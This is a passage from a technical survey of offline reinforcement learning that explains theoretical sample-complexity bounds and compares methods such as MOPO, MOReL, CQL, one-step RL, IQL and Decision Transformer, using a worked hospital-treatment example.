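loss ≤ 2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)]

where the sum runs over all decisions and the average is over the states and actions of the best policy. The factor of 2 allows for an estimate that is already too low by Γ before the method subtracts Γ again.

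In the clinic, the penalties along "A, then X" add up to 0.089, so the loss is at most 0.18 if the penalties are valid in both directions. For Q-learning, the corresponding limit also includes the uncertainty of the plan it chose, "B, then Y". That uncertainty is 0.57, which raises the limit to 0.66.

The theorem holds even if the physicians change their habits over time, including in response to earlier results. Like the g-formula, it assumes that the physicians do not act on unrecorded signs that also predict recovery.

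Counting patients is impossible when states rarely repeat. Jin and colleagues also treat problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The penalty is then

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ is the list of features for the state and action, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged decisions plus the identity matrix. The penalty is large for combinations of features that the log rarely contains. With one feature per state and action, it reduces to β/√(n + 1). Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the resulting bound in general by more than a factor of about β, which grows with d and the horizon.

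### From expert logs to broad ones

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a log by a single number, C\*, which is the concentrability coefficient calculated for the best policy alone. If the log comes from the best policy itself, C\* is 1. In the clinic, the coefficient that covers every policy is 160, but C\* is 1.1 because the best plan gives A to everyone and the physicians gave it to 90%.

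For a single decision with S types of patients and N records, they prove that pessimism has an expected loss of order

√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method does better in the worst case. With 100 types and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 for an expert log and 0.11 for C\* = 2. On expert data, ten times as many records reduce it tenfold, but on broader data only about threefold.

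The method can be used without knowing which kind of log one has. Where the best treatment is also by far the most common, its penalty is much smaller than the others, so pessimism behaves like imitation. When there are several types of patients, copying the most common treatment can fail however large the log is, because the physicians may usually choose the wrong treatment for some types. When there is only one type and the best treatment accounts for more than half the records, copying does better than pessimism, with a chance of error that falls exponentially with N.

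The guarantee is much weaker in practice for long tasks. The bound is of order √(SC\*/((1−γ)⁵N)). With γ = 0.99, S = 100 states and C\* = 2, reducing the bound to 1% of the largest possible return takes about N = two trillion records, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding lower bound does not rule out doing this with about 100 million. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that a finer penalty would close most of this gap.

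Jiang and Xie describe a version for large state spaces. For each policy, the learner keeps every candidate Q-function that fits the log closely and judges the policy by the lowest value any of them gives. It chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The candidates must include the true Q-function of every policy under consideration. They must also satisfy Bellman completeness for the comparison policy, but not for the others, meaning that applying that policy's backup to any candidate gives another candidate. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) applies the same idea to simulators, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across all simulators that fit the log.

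*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends single-policy guarantees to tasks that never end and are scored by average reward per step. In these tasks, the log must cover the states that a good policy visits in the long run and also the states where the policy has not yet settled into its long-run behavior.

### Linear values can still require exponential data

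*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved that the number of samples needed can grow as (d/2)ᴴ, where d is the number of features and H is the number of successive decisions. This holds even if the Q-function of every policy is linear and the data vary in every feature. In ordinary regression, a linear relationship and data that vary in this way are enough to predict new cases accurately.

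With eight features and ten decisions, their construction works as follows:

1. Each decision has four ordinary states and one special state. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next special state and the other to the next ordinary state of the same number. A special state always leads to the next special state.
2. Ordinary states pay nothing until the last decision, which pays +1 or −1 with an average of r.
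3. The features of a special state are half the sum of the features of four ordinary state-action pairs. Linearity then makes the special state worth twice as much as each of those pairs. Wang and colleagues choose the rewards in special states so that this is true.
4. The value therefore doubles at every decision. If r is 1/1,024, the first special state is worth 1. If r is 0, it is worth 0.

All ordinary states and both actions appear equally often in the log, so it covers the eight features as evenly as possible. It contains no decisions in special states. To find the value of the first special state, the learner must distinguish a reward that averages 1/1,024 from one that averages 0. This takes on the order of a million samples, or about a trillion when there are twenty decisions.

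The difficulty disappears if the log covers the features of the policy's next actions well enough that errors do not multiply from one decision to the next. It also disappears under Bellman completeness, which requires the backup of every candidate value function to be linear. In the construction, a backup is linear only when the next special state is assigned exactly its true value, so completeness rules out the doubling.

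The theorem describes a worst case, in which the policy starts in a state where the log contains no decisions and every decision amplifies the error by the same factor. A hospital's log, by contrast, normally contains the condition in which its patients arrive. Wang and colleagues also prove a version for logs produced by a single policy, but under a weaker assumption about which Q-functions are linear. The main practical lesson is that varied features do not make up for missing states and actions.

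### Covering every reachable state is not enough either

The log in that example omitted states that the policy visits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that learning can be hard even when the log covers everything that any policy can reach. The difficulty comes from over-coverage, meaning that the log also contains states that no policy can reach.

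An invented example shows how this can happen. A hospital chooses between treatment K, which has a known recovery rate of 3/8, and treatment N. After N, each patient has one of a million detailed profiles, all of which belong to a hidden group. The log contains outcomes for every profile, including those outside the group, which never occur at this hospital. Patients with profiles in the group either recover or do not, while the others either do not recover or reach an outcome Z, whose value is missing from the log.

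| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profiles in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Recovery rate in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z outside the group | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every profile | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| All logged profiles: recovery, Z, neither | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |

K is better in case 1 and N in case 2, but the overall results in the log are the same in both. The learner has two candidate Q-functions, one for each case. Each gives every profile the same value, so the learner can't use either to identify the hidden group. To tell the cases apart, the learner needs profiles that appear more than once, for example after N and again in the records of outcomes. With a million profiles, a small log will contain few repeats.

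Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. This holds even when there are only two candidate Q-functions, they include the correct one for every policy, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

Bellman completeness again removes the difficulty. In case 1, backing up the wrong Q-function gives 1/4 for profiles in the group and 3/4 for those outside it. A complete set of candidates would have to include this function, which reveals the group. But completeness is a demanding assumption, because adding one function to a complete set can make the set incomplete. Jiang and Xie point out that a larger neural network may therefore satisfy the assumption less well than a smaller one.

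Unreachable states are unusual in a log from the task itself, so a second theorem covers logs produced by policies, where the extra states are reachable but rare. The required number of samples is at least proportional to the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where S is the number of states and C is the limit on the concentrability coefficient. For a trillion states, the first quantity is only about 13. For C = 64, the second is 4. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but its lower bound is too small to be informative for logs of realistic size. It also assumes that one profile provides no information about similar ones beyond what the candidate Q-functions contain, whereas real patients with similar profiles often respond similarly.

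### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, showed that even completeness is not always enough when the log covers only the best policy. They assume that the candidates include the optimal Q-function but do not require them to include the Q-functions of other policies, as Jiang and Xie's guarantee does. This is the natural setting for CQL.

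In this construction, one of two first actions gives a reward larger by a small amount, Δ, and leads to a large group of states, B. The other leads to a similar group, A. Every state in both groups has an optimal value of 1. The learner can obtain that reward from B with an action recorded in the log, but from A it must choose between two unrecorded actions, only one of which gives the reward. The learner has access to these optimal values but cannot tell which first action leads to B, the only group from which it can reliably obtain the reward.

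The learner can find this out from the small difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by seeing the same state twice, which takes about √S samples, where S is the number of states. To keep its loss to at most ε, it needs at least on the order of 1/ε times the smaller of these two sample counts.

Liu and colleagues separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing a safe policy when several Q-functions remain plausible. The choice is easier when there is a clear gap between the best action and the next best, or when there is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With such a penalty, they reduce the data a form of Q-learning needs to reach error ε from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of sixteen. They also give the first such guarantee for CQL with function approximation.

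Some combinations of assumptions remain unresolved. *A Tutorial* (2025) lists one in which the candidates include every policy's Q-function, the log covers a single good policy, and the data were collected by following a policy. It conjectures that these conditions are sufficient but gives no proof.

### Training inside a learned simulator

A model-based method trains its policy inside a simulator learned from the log, so it can try sequences that are not in the log. State shift then affects training as well as deployment, because the policy may enter regions where the simulator is wrong and learn to exploit its errors.

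In 2020, two groups added pessimism to such simulators. Yu, Thomas and colleagues, in *MOPO*, reduce the simulated reward wherever the simulator is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an upper bound on the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ is a weight that converts this error into lost reward. If u is valid and λ is large enough, the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total uncertainty that the other policy accumulates in the simulator. This guarantee has the same form as that of Jin and colleagues, and it implies that the learned policy cannot do much worse than the behaviour policy if the simulator is accurate on logged behaviour.

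With the Hoeffding penalties from the clinic as u, the learner still chooses B then Y when λ is below about 0.16. It chooses A then Y when λ is between 0.16 and 0.66, and the best plan, A then X, when λ is above 0.66.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, which has a low reward and which the policy can never leave. If the clinic counted any treatment with fewer than 20 patients as unknown, choosing Y would end the simulation with no recovery, so the learner would choose A and X.

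*MOReL*'s guarantee has two main terms. One grows with the simulator's error in the known region and with the square of the horizon. The other is proportional to the average of γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps before the best policy first enters the unknown region. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.61 if this happens after 50 steps and 0.007 after 500. A log can therefore omit states that the best policy reaches only late without weakening the guarantee much.

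Kidambi and colleagues tested *MOReL* on 20 logs from four simulated robots, and it had the best result on 12. *MOPO* did well on varied logs but less well on logs from a single partly trained policy. It also handled two tasks that required behaviour beyond the log. In one, the log showed a robot running, the researchers changed the rewards to favour jumping, and *MOPO* obtained a higher return than any episode in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field, in which model-based methods do better on random data and policy constraints do better on near-expert data.

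### The difficulty of measuring uncertainty

Both guarantees depend on a valid measure of the simulator's error, which neither method has in practice. Both instead estimate the error using several networks trained on the same log. *MOPO* uses the largest spread that any network predicts for the next state, while *MOReL* uses the largest disagreement between two networks' predictions. If the networks make the same mistake, they will agree, and the mistake can't be detected from the log.

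Resampling the clinic's log shows how such measures can fail. Suppose the clinic trains many value tables, each on a random resample of the five patients who received Y, and uses the lowest estimate. The lowest estimate for Y is 0.4 or less only about 45% of the time with ten tables, but about 95% of the time with fifty. If all five patients had recovered, every table would give Y a value of 1 and the tables would show no uncertainty, while a penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality would still lower the estimate by 0.55.

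Yu, Kumar and colleagues avoided uncertainty estimates in *COMBO* (2021) after finding, on the jumping task and a similar one, that the networks' predicted spread was a poor guide to the simulator's true error. *COMBO* applies CQL's idea to simulated experience, lowering the Q-values of states and actions that the simulator generates and raising the Q-values of those in the log. The penalty therefore also applies to unfamiliar states, whereas CQL applies it only at logged ones. Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's average value and report results at least as good as those of earlier methods on standard benchmarks. The method still needs a weight for the penalty, and it lowers values from the simulator even when they are accurate.

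Ensembles can also work without a simulator. The CQL researchers had found that taking the lowest of 20 Q-functions did not prevent enormous overestimates on Hopper. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) got good results on Hopper with the same rule, but needed up to 500 networks. Adding networks makes the lowest estimate more pessimistic. If the networks' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is 3.0 below. An and colleagues reduced the number of networks to between 10 and 50 by training them to respond differently to small changes in the action.

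*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses just two Q-networks and takes their average minus β times half their difference as a lower bound. It moves the policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises this bound, and uses the adjusted action in both the Bellman backup and policy training. This distance shrinks to zero as training proceeds. The method improved TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL, which represents the policy with a generative model. All experiments set β to 1, which makes the lower bound equal to the smaller of the two Q-values, the quantity TD3 has used in its targets since 2018.

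## Learning without asking about untried actions, 2021 to 2022

Constraints, penalties and ensembles are meant to limit the harm from value estimates for actions that the log rarely or never contains. Two methods from 2021 train their Q-functions without using estimates for unlogged actions. One-step reinforcement learning estimates the value of the behaviour policy and improves on that policy once. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best logged actions in each state. A third approach, return-conditioned learning, does not use a Q-function.

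### One round of improvement

Most deep offline methods alternate many times between estimating the value of the current policy and improving it. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, stopped after the first round:

1. Fit a model of the behaviour policy by behaviour cloning.
2. Estimate the behaviour policy's Q-function with the backup Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the log records in s′. Researchers call this update SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.
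3. Improve the policy once against this fixed Q-function, while limiting how far it departs from the logged behaviour.

They tried three versions of the last step. The first draws several actions from the cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value, like a simplified BCQ. The second uses a KL penalty, and the third imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high values.

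In the clinic, the SARSA backup values the severe state at 0.51, so the learner stays with A. If nothing limits the last step, the learner still picks Y for severe patients, because it estimates Y's value at 0.8 and the alternative's at 0.5. The resulting plan has a true recovery rate of 0.66, far better than Q-learning's 0.38 but slightly below the physicians' 0.665.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their three versions with the best scores that *D4RL* had reported for methods with repeated improvement. On 10 of 16 logs, at least one version did better. To rule out differences in implementation, they also ran the KL version with one round, with five rounds, and as an actor-critic method that alternates small updates. The table averages their results over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

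| Source of the log | One round | Five rounds | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The penalty strength was chosen from six values by running the policies in the simulator. The one-round method was less sensitive to this choice than the others, which often improved at first and then collapsed if the penalty was weak.

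### Why repeated evaluation magnifies errors

Brandfonbrener and colleagues separate two causes of these collapses. One is distribution shift, which leaves fewer relevant records as the policy moves away from the logged behaviour. They call the other iterative error exploitation, which occurs because every round uses the same data. Suppose each state and action has a fixed error ε(s, a) that depends only on the log. The estimated value of a policy π is then

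Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Σ γᵗ · E[ε(sₜ, aₜ)]

where Q is the policy's true value and the average is over the states and actions that follow under π. The errors act like extra rewards. Each round of improvement finds a policy that collects more of them, and the next evaluation carries them back to earlier decisions.

In the clinic, the only error is that Y looks 0.5 better in the log than it is. If nothing limits the improvement, two rounds are enough to reach the worst plan.

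| Policy | Patients given Y | Estimated recovery rate | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' mixture | 0.5% | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| After one round: A, then Y | 10% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| After two rounds: B, then Y | 80% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The first round switches severe patients to Y. The second evaluation therefore values the severe state at 0.8, and the second improvement switches everyone to B.

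To separate the two causes, the researchers saved policies at different points of actor-critic training on HalfCheetah, then trained new Q-functions for them on fresh data from a clone of the behaviour policy. The squared error still tended to grow as the policies moved further from the logged behaviour, but the systematic overestimation disappeared. In the clinic, a fresh log would contain about five new patients on Y. Their average outcome could be too high or too low, but it would not be high merely because the learner had chosen Y for its high average in the old log.

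The one-round method also has a theoretical justification. It estimates the behaviour policy's advantages, as the performance difference lemma requires, but averages them over the logged states instead of those the new policy visits. This still gives a lower bound on the new policy's improvement if that policy stays close to the behaviour policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues know of no similar guarantee for repeated rounds.

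More rounds can help when the log covers the noisy parts of the task well. In a gridworld with one good square and many bad squares with noisy rewards, one round produced the best policy when the logged behaviour was 20% optimal and 80% random. When the worst possible behaviour replaced the optimal part, several rounds did much better than one. The new log visited the noisy squares more often, so the estimates for those squares were more accurate. It also visited the good square less often, so the behaviour policy's values gave less information about how to get there.

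### Implicit Q-learning

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) wanted to keep repeated backups while using only logged actions. When states rarely repeat, each state usually has only one logged action, so there are no others to take a maximum over. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead trains a network V(s) to predict a high value among the actions the behaviour policy takes in similar states.

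It does this by expectile regression. Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error u² and so predicts the average. Expectile regression weights the squared error by τ when the true value is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so the best prediction lies above the average. IQL alternates between two losses:

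- For V: the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u² over the logged states and actions, where u = Q(s, a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise
- For Q: the average of [r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a)]² over the logged transitions

A single network trained with the expectile loss on r + γ · Q(s′, a′) would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by luck. In the clinic, X cures half of the severe patients. If the learner applied the expectile with τ = 0.9 directly to their outcomes of 0 and 1, it would value X at 0.9 and prefer it to a treatment that always gave a reward of 0.8. IQL avoids this by training Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes, and using the expectile only for V, where it is taken over actions. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) notes that the separate V network is unnecessary when outcomes are deterministic, and applies the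 expectile loss to Q directly.

With τ = 0.5, V is the behaviour policy's average value, as in the one-step method. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, V approaches the value of the best policy within the behaviour policy's support as τ approaches 1. They tune τ because values close to 1 make the optimization harder.

### The expectile in the clinic

For severe patients, the expectile v is the point at which the weighted errors on both sides balance:

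τ · 5 · (0.8 − v) = (1 − τ) · 165 · (v − 0.5)

The left side covers the five patients on Y and the right side the 165 on X.

| τ | Value of the severe state | A | B | Plan with the highest values | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.55 | A, then Y | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.59 | A, then Y | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | B, then Y | 0.38 |

The value passes 0.7 when τ reaches about 0.985, and the method again makes the wrong choice at stage 1. Every backup in this calculation uses a logged treatment. Avoiding unlogged actions therefore removes the errors a network makes when estimating their values, but a rare action can still be overvalued if its few recorded results were lucky.

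At lower settings of τ, the protection comes from Y's small share of the log. As with CQL, the number of patients makes no difference. With τ = 0.9, IQL would still value the severe state at 0.56 if the log were a hundred times larger.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and a value of 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding noise. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking and running robots and 0.9 for AntMaze.

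### Turning the values into a policy

IQL's value training involves no policy, so the method needs a separate extraction step. It uses advantage-weighted regression, a form of behaviour cloning in which each logged action counts with weight

exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / w)

Actions better than V get more weight in training, and worse ones get less. A large w gives a policy close to plain behaviour cloning, and as w shrinks, the policy approaches choosing the best logged action. If the policy can represent any mixture of actions, the solution is the same as with a KL penalty of weight w. Kostrikov and colleagues used w = 0.1 for AntMaze and about 0.33 for the walking and running robots.

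This step reduces the effect of the clinic's mistake. With w = 0.1, the policy gives Y to 38% of severe patients at every τ. It gives B to 4% of patients when τ is 0.9 and to 12% when τ is 0.99. The true recovery rates are 66.4% and 65.0%, respectively, so the policy with τ = 0.99 does far better than the plan with the highest estimated value, under which only 38% of patients recover.

The same caution is harmful when the physicians usually choose badly. Suppose they had given B to 900 patients and A to 100, with the same results among severe patients. With τ = 0.9, IQL would correctly value A above B, at 0.69 to 0.59, but the extracted policy would still give B to 78% of patients.

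The weighting also keeps untried actions out of policy training, but the trained policy may still choose them. Kostrikov and colleagues represent the policy as a bell curve over actions. As with TD3+BC, when the log contains several good actions for similar states, the centre of the fitted curve can lie between them, on an untried action.

### Joining parts of different records

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists compositionality, the ability to recombine good parts of different trajectories, among the desirable properties of an offline method. Researchers usually call this stitching. The maze learner was stitching when it followed one recorded route to a junction and another from there to the exit.

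The one-step method is weaker at this because it values each action as if the logged behaviour continued afterwards, which is also why it kept the clinic's learner with A. Suppose Y really cured 90% of severe patients, and a very large log showed this accurately, but the physicians gave it to only 10% of them. The best plan would be B followed by Y, with a recovery rate of 0.86. The one-step method would value the severe state at 0.54 and choose A followed by Y, with a rate of 0.72. IQL would find the best plan once τ exceeded 0.9.

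The one-step method can still combine records to some extent. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) applies it to industrial process control and searches for the best action at each moment. Each action is chosen as if historical practice will follow it, but a new search then chooses the next action instead. The resulting sequence can therefore combine actions from different historical runs and may achieve higher returns than any of them.

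Kostrikov and colleagues compared the one-step method with IQL in a small U-shaped maze. The log contained one optimal route and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the learner to a random square. Under the one-step method, the values faded quickly with distance from the goal because the behaviour policy seldom reached it from far away, and the resulting policy was poor. With τ = 0.95, IQL's values closely matched the true optimal ones.

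The gap is widest in AntMaze, where the larger mazes have few or no recorded routes from start to goal. These averages come from the scores Kostrikov and colleagues report.

| Method | Nine robot logs | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best 10% of trajectories | 74.0 | 56.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-step | 76.1 | 62.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
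| IQL | 76.9 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 |

Cloning just the best tenth of the trajectories comes within three points of IQL on the logs from walking and running robots. Those logs contain many nearly optimal trajectories, so a good score there is little evidence of stitching. Repeated backups seem to account for much of the difference in the mazes, since CQL, which also uses them, succeeded in 57% of attempts in the medium maze, and IQL did better there with a larger τ.

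In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues question whether repeated backups are always necessary. They point out that trajectories in realistic tasks almost never meet in exactly the same state, so even a method with backups can stitch only if its network treats similar states alike. They tested programs that moved boxes on a grid. In one test, the programs practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, the programs practised with some boxes already in place and then had to move them all.

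Methods that learned from complete observed returns, without bootstrapping, also achieved some stitching. Bootstrapping improved results slightly, but a larger network helped more. These methods collected their own data, so the result may not hold for a fixed log.

### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated the problem as sequence prediction. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return that the trajectory went on to achieve. The operator then specifies a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually accompanied such returns in the data. They reported that the method matched or outperformed leading offline methods on Atari, simulated robots and a task that tests memory.

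With unlimited data, such a model learns the probability

P(a | s, g) = π_b(a|s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the requested return. An action becomes more likely if trajectories that contain it often ended with that return. This is sound when actions determine the outcome, but fails when luck plays a part.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that appear equally often in the log. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but has an average return of −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds contain the safe action and one-third the gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the actions in these proportions and obtains −0.17 on average. More data would not help, because conditioning on a return of 1 excludes the records in which the gamble failed.

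The clinic example has a milder form of this problem. A model that sees only the patient's current state and is conditioned on recovery gives B to 8% of patients and Y to 5% of severe ones. The target return is 1, but the model's true recovery rate is 0.667, barely above the physicians' 0.665. Most patients recover on either treatment, so a patient's recovery is weak evidence about which treatment was better.

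Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that a trajectory's group gives no information about chance events, then conditions on the group's average return. In the game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.70 for CQL and 0.57 for a Decision Transformer. But averaging removes the effect of luck only when the groups are large. A group of the clinic's five patients on Y would still average 0.8.

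Deterministic tasks can also cause trouble. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that the loss is at most

ε · (1/α + 3) · H²

if the request is well chosen and data are unlimited. Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its deterministic outcome, α is the smallest share of trajectories from any starting state that achieve the requested return, and H is the horizon. In a deterministic task ε is zero, so the bound vanishes. With a finite log, however, α still matters. The paper constructs a deterministic task in which only about one trajectory in 10^(H/2) has a return high enough to reveal the better first action. With H = 20, that is one in ten billion. A method with Bellman backups needs only to see the individual transitions.

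Stitching fails for a related reason. Suppose some recorded routes run from the start to a junction and then turn the wrong way, while others begin elsewhere, pass through the junction and reach the goal. No route from the start earned the reward, so the log contains no example of what to do at the start when the operator asks for that reward. In a simulated version, a Decision Transformer failed completely because it conditions on the whole history, and every history from the start led the wrong way. A simpler model that saw only the current state succeeded, but it failed too once the researchers added a third group of routes that turned away from the junction at the start. This suggests that it had mainly been following the most common behaviour.

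Return-conditioned models did well when the dataset was small and already showed good behavior. For example, a Decision Transformer did better than IQL when both were trained on 25 human demonstrations of twirling a pen.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Values used in training | What it can improve | What remains exposed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Logged actions in the backups, possibly others in the final step | Each decision, assuming that the logged behaviour continues | Overrated actions in the final step |
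| IQL | Logged actions only | Whole sequences of logged actions | Rare lucky actions, especially at high τ |
| Return-conditioned | None | The choice among behaviours that achieved different returns | Lucky outcomes and returns that the log does not contain |

All three are also exposed to state shift, because they train only on logged states and do not check which states the new policy will visit.

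IQL's performance depends heavily on implementation details. Kang and colleagues changed one detail at a time on the nine robot logs, and five of the changes each lowered the total score of 692 by more than 100 points. A higher τ lowered the score by 16.2%. Training the policy after the values instead of alongside them lowered it by 16.3%, although in theory the order makes no difference. CRR and CQL both scored higher than IQL on these logs once their own implementation choices were tuned.

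More recent work suggests that the number of improvement steps matters less by itself than their size and how they are combined. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) replaced TD3+BC's single policy with a chain of four. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, each later one to the policy before it, and only the last is deployed. When the total permitted change was small, the chain (69.1) and the single policy (66.6) scored about the same. When it was moderate, the chain scored 79.9 and the single policy 41.9.

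Part of the gain may come from safer training targets, because the targets come from the first policy in the chain, which stays closer to the data. In a separate test, tying the later policies to the first one instead of to their immediate predecessors made little difference on average. With IQL's values and advantage-weighted regression, longer chains helped on one Hopper log, but on expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah their performance collapsed at a setting where a single step still worked well.

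## New states and long tasks, 2024 to 2026

The methods described so far deal mainly with actions that are rare or absent in the log. From 2024, several studies turned to two problems that remain even when a learner handles such actions well. A policy may act badly in states missing from the log, and errors may build up over hundreds of decisions even when the log covers every state and action.

### Separating the values from the policy

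Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, examined which part of an offline method limits its performance. They trained value functions on datasets of several sizes, then extracted policies from each one, again using datasets of several sizes. If performance rises mainly with the amount of data used for one of these steps, that step is the bottleneck.

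The study compared three ways to learn values: IQL, the SARSA backup of the one-step method, and contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely the logged behaviour is to reach a given goal after a given action. It also compared three ways to extract a policy from those values. The first is weighted imitation, which IQL normally uses. The second is a constrained policy gradient, as in TD3+BC, which raises the Q-value of the policy's action while pulling that action towards the logged one. The third draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

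The table shows some of the results from eight robot tasks and 15,488 training runs. Each score is an average over all combinations of dataset sizes, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task and value method | Weighted imitation | Constrained gradient | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-cheetah, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| gc-antmaze-large, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
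| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| antmaze-large, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d4rl-hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The constrained gradient matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The exception was IQL on gc-roboverse, a task in which a robot arm arranges objects using camera images. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value method, except on antmaze-large, where SARSA's values led to a score of 0 with every extraction method.

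Park and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results of weighted imitation. First, it averages logged actions, so it cannot go beyond them, whereas a policy trained with the Q-function's gradient can move slightly past the data. Second, it may depend on very few records, because a transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². On small datasets, the policy overfits to such heavily weighted transitions. Third, every logged action has a positive weight, even a bad one, so a large network that memorizes the log may just copy it.

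Following the learned values more closely helps only if those values are accurate. In the clinic, weighted imitation limited the damage when IQL overestimated the value of "B, then Y". The researchers tuned the extraction step for each combination of dataset sizes by running the policies, which an offline user cannot do.

### Good on logged states, worse on visited ones

To study unfamiliar states, the researchers measured the squared difference between each policy's actions and a trained expert's on three sets of states: logged states used in training, logged states held back from training, and states the policy visited when it controlled the robot. They did this on six D4RL tasks while IQL agents, first trained offline, continued to learn from new experience.

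In many of these tasks, the error fell on the visited states but stayed flat on both sets of logged states, even as performance improved. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy for logged states as the data allow, and that the remaining differences come mostly from how the policy behaves in other states.

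The measure has weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that where several actions are equally good, a policy can differ from the expert and still be right. The visited states also change during training. A policy that makes fewer mistakes reaches difficult states less often, so its average error can fall by more than its error in any given state.

Another experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train two goal-reaching policies for a maze, each with a different description of the states. The descriptions contained the same information, because a reversible transformation of the robot's coordinates turned one into the other. The two policies had nearly identical errors on the logged states, but one had a lower error on the states it visited and performed much better. Behaviour cloning has no Q-function, so the difference cannot come from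 one.

These results move attention from action shift to state shift. Pessimism and policy constraints mainly affect the choice of actions in logged states, and few methods control what the policy does in other states. The results do not show how much action shift still matters in methods such as CQL and TD3+BC, where the learned policy affects the training of the Q-function. The study's three value methods learn only from logged actions, so unlogged actions could not corrupt their targets. The study also covers only continuous actions. When there are few possible actions, a program can choose one directly from the Q-function, without a separate extraction step.

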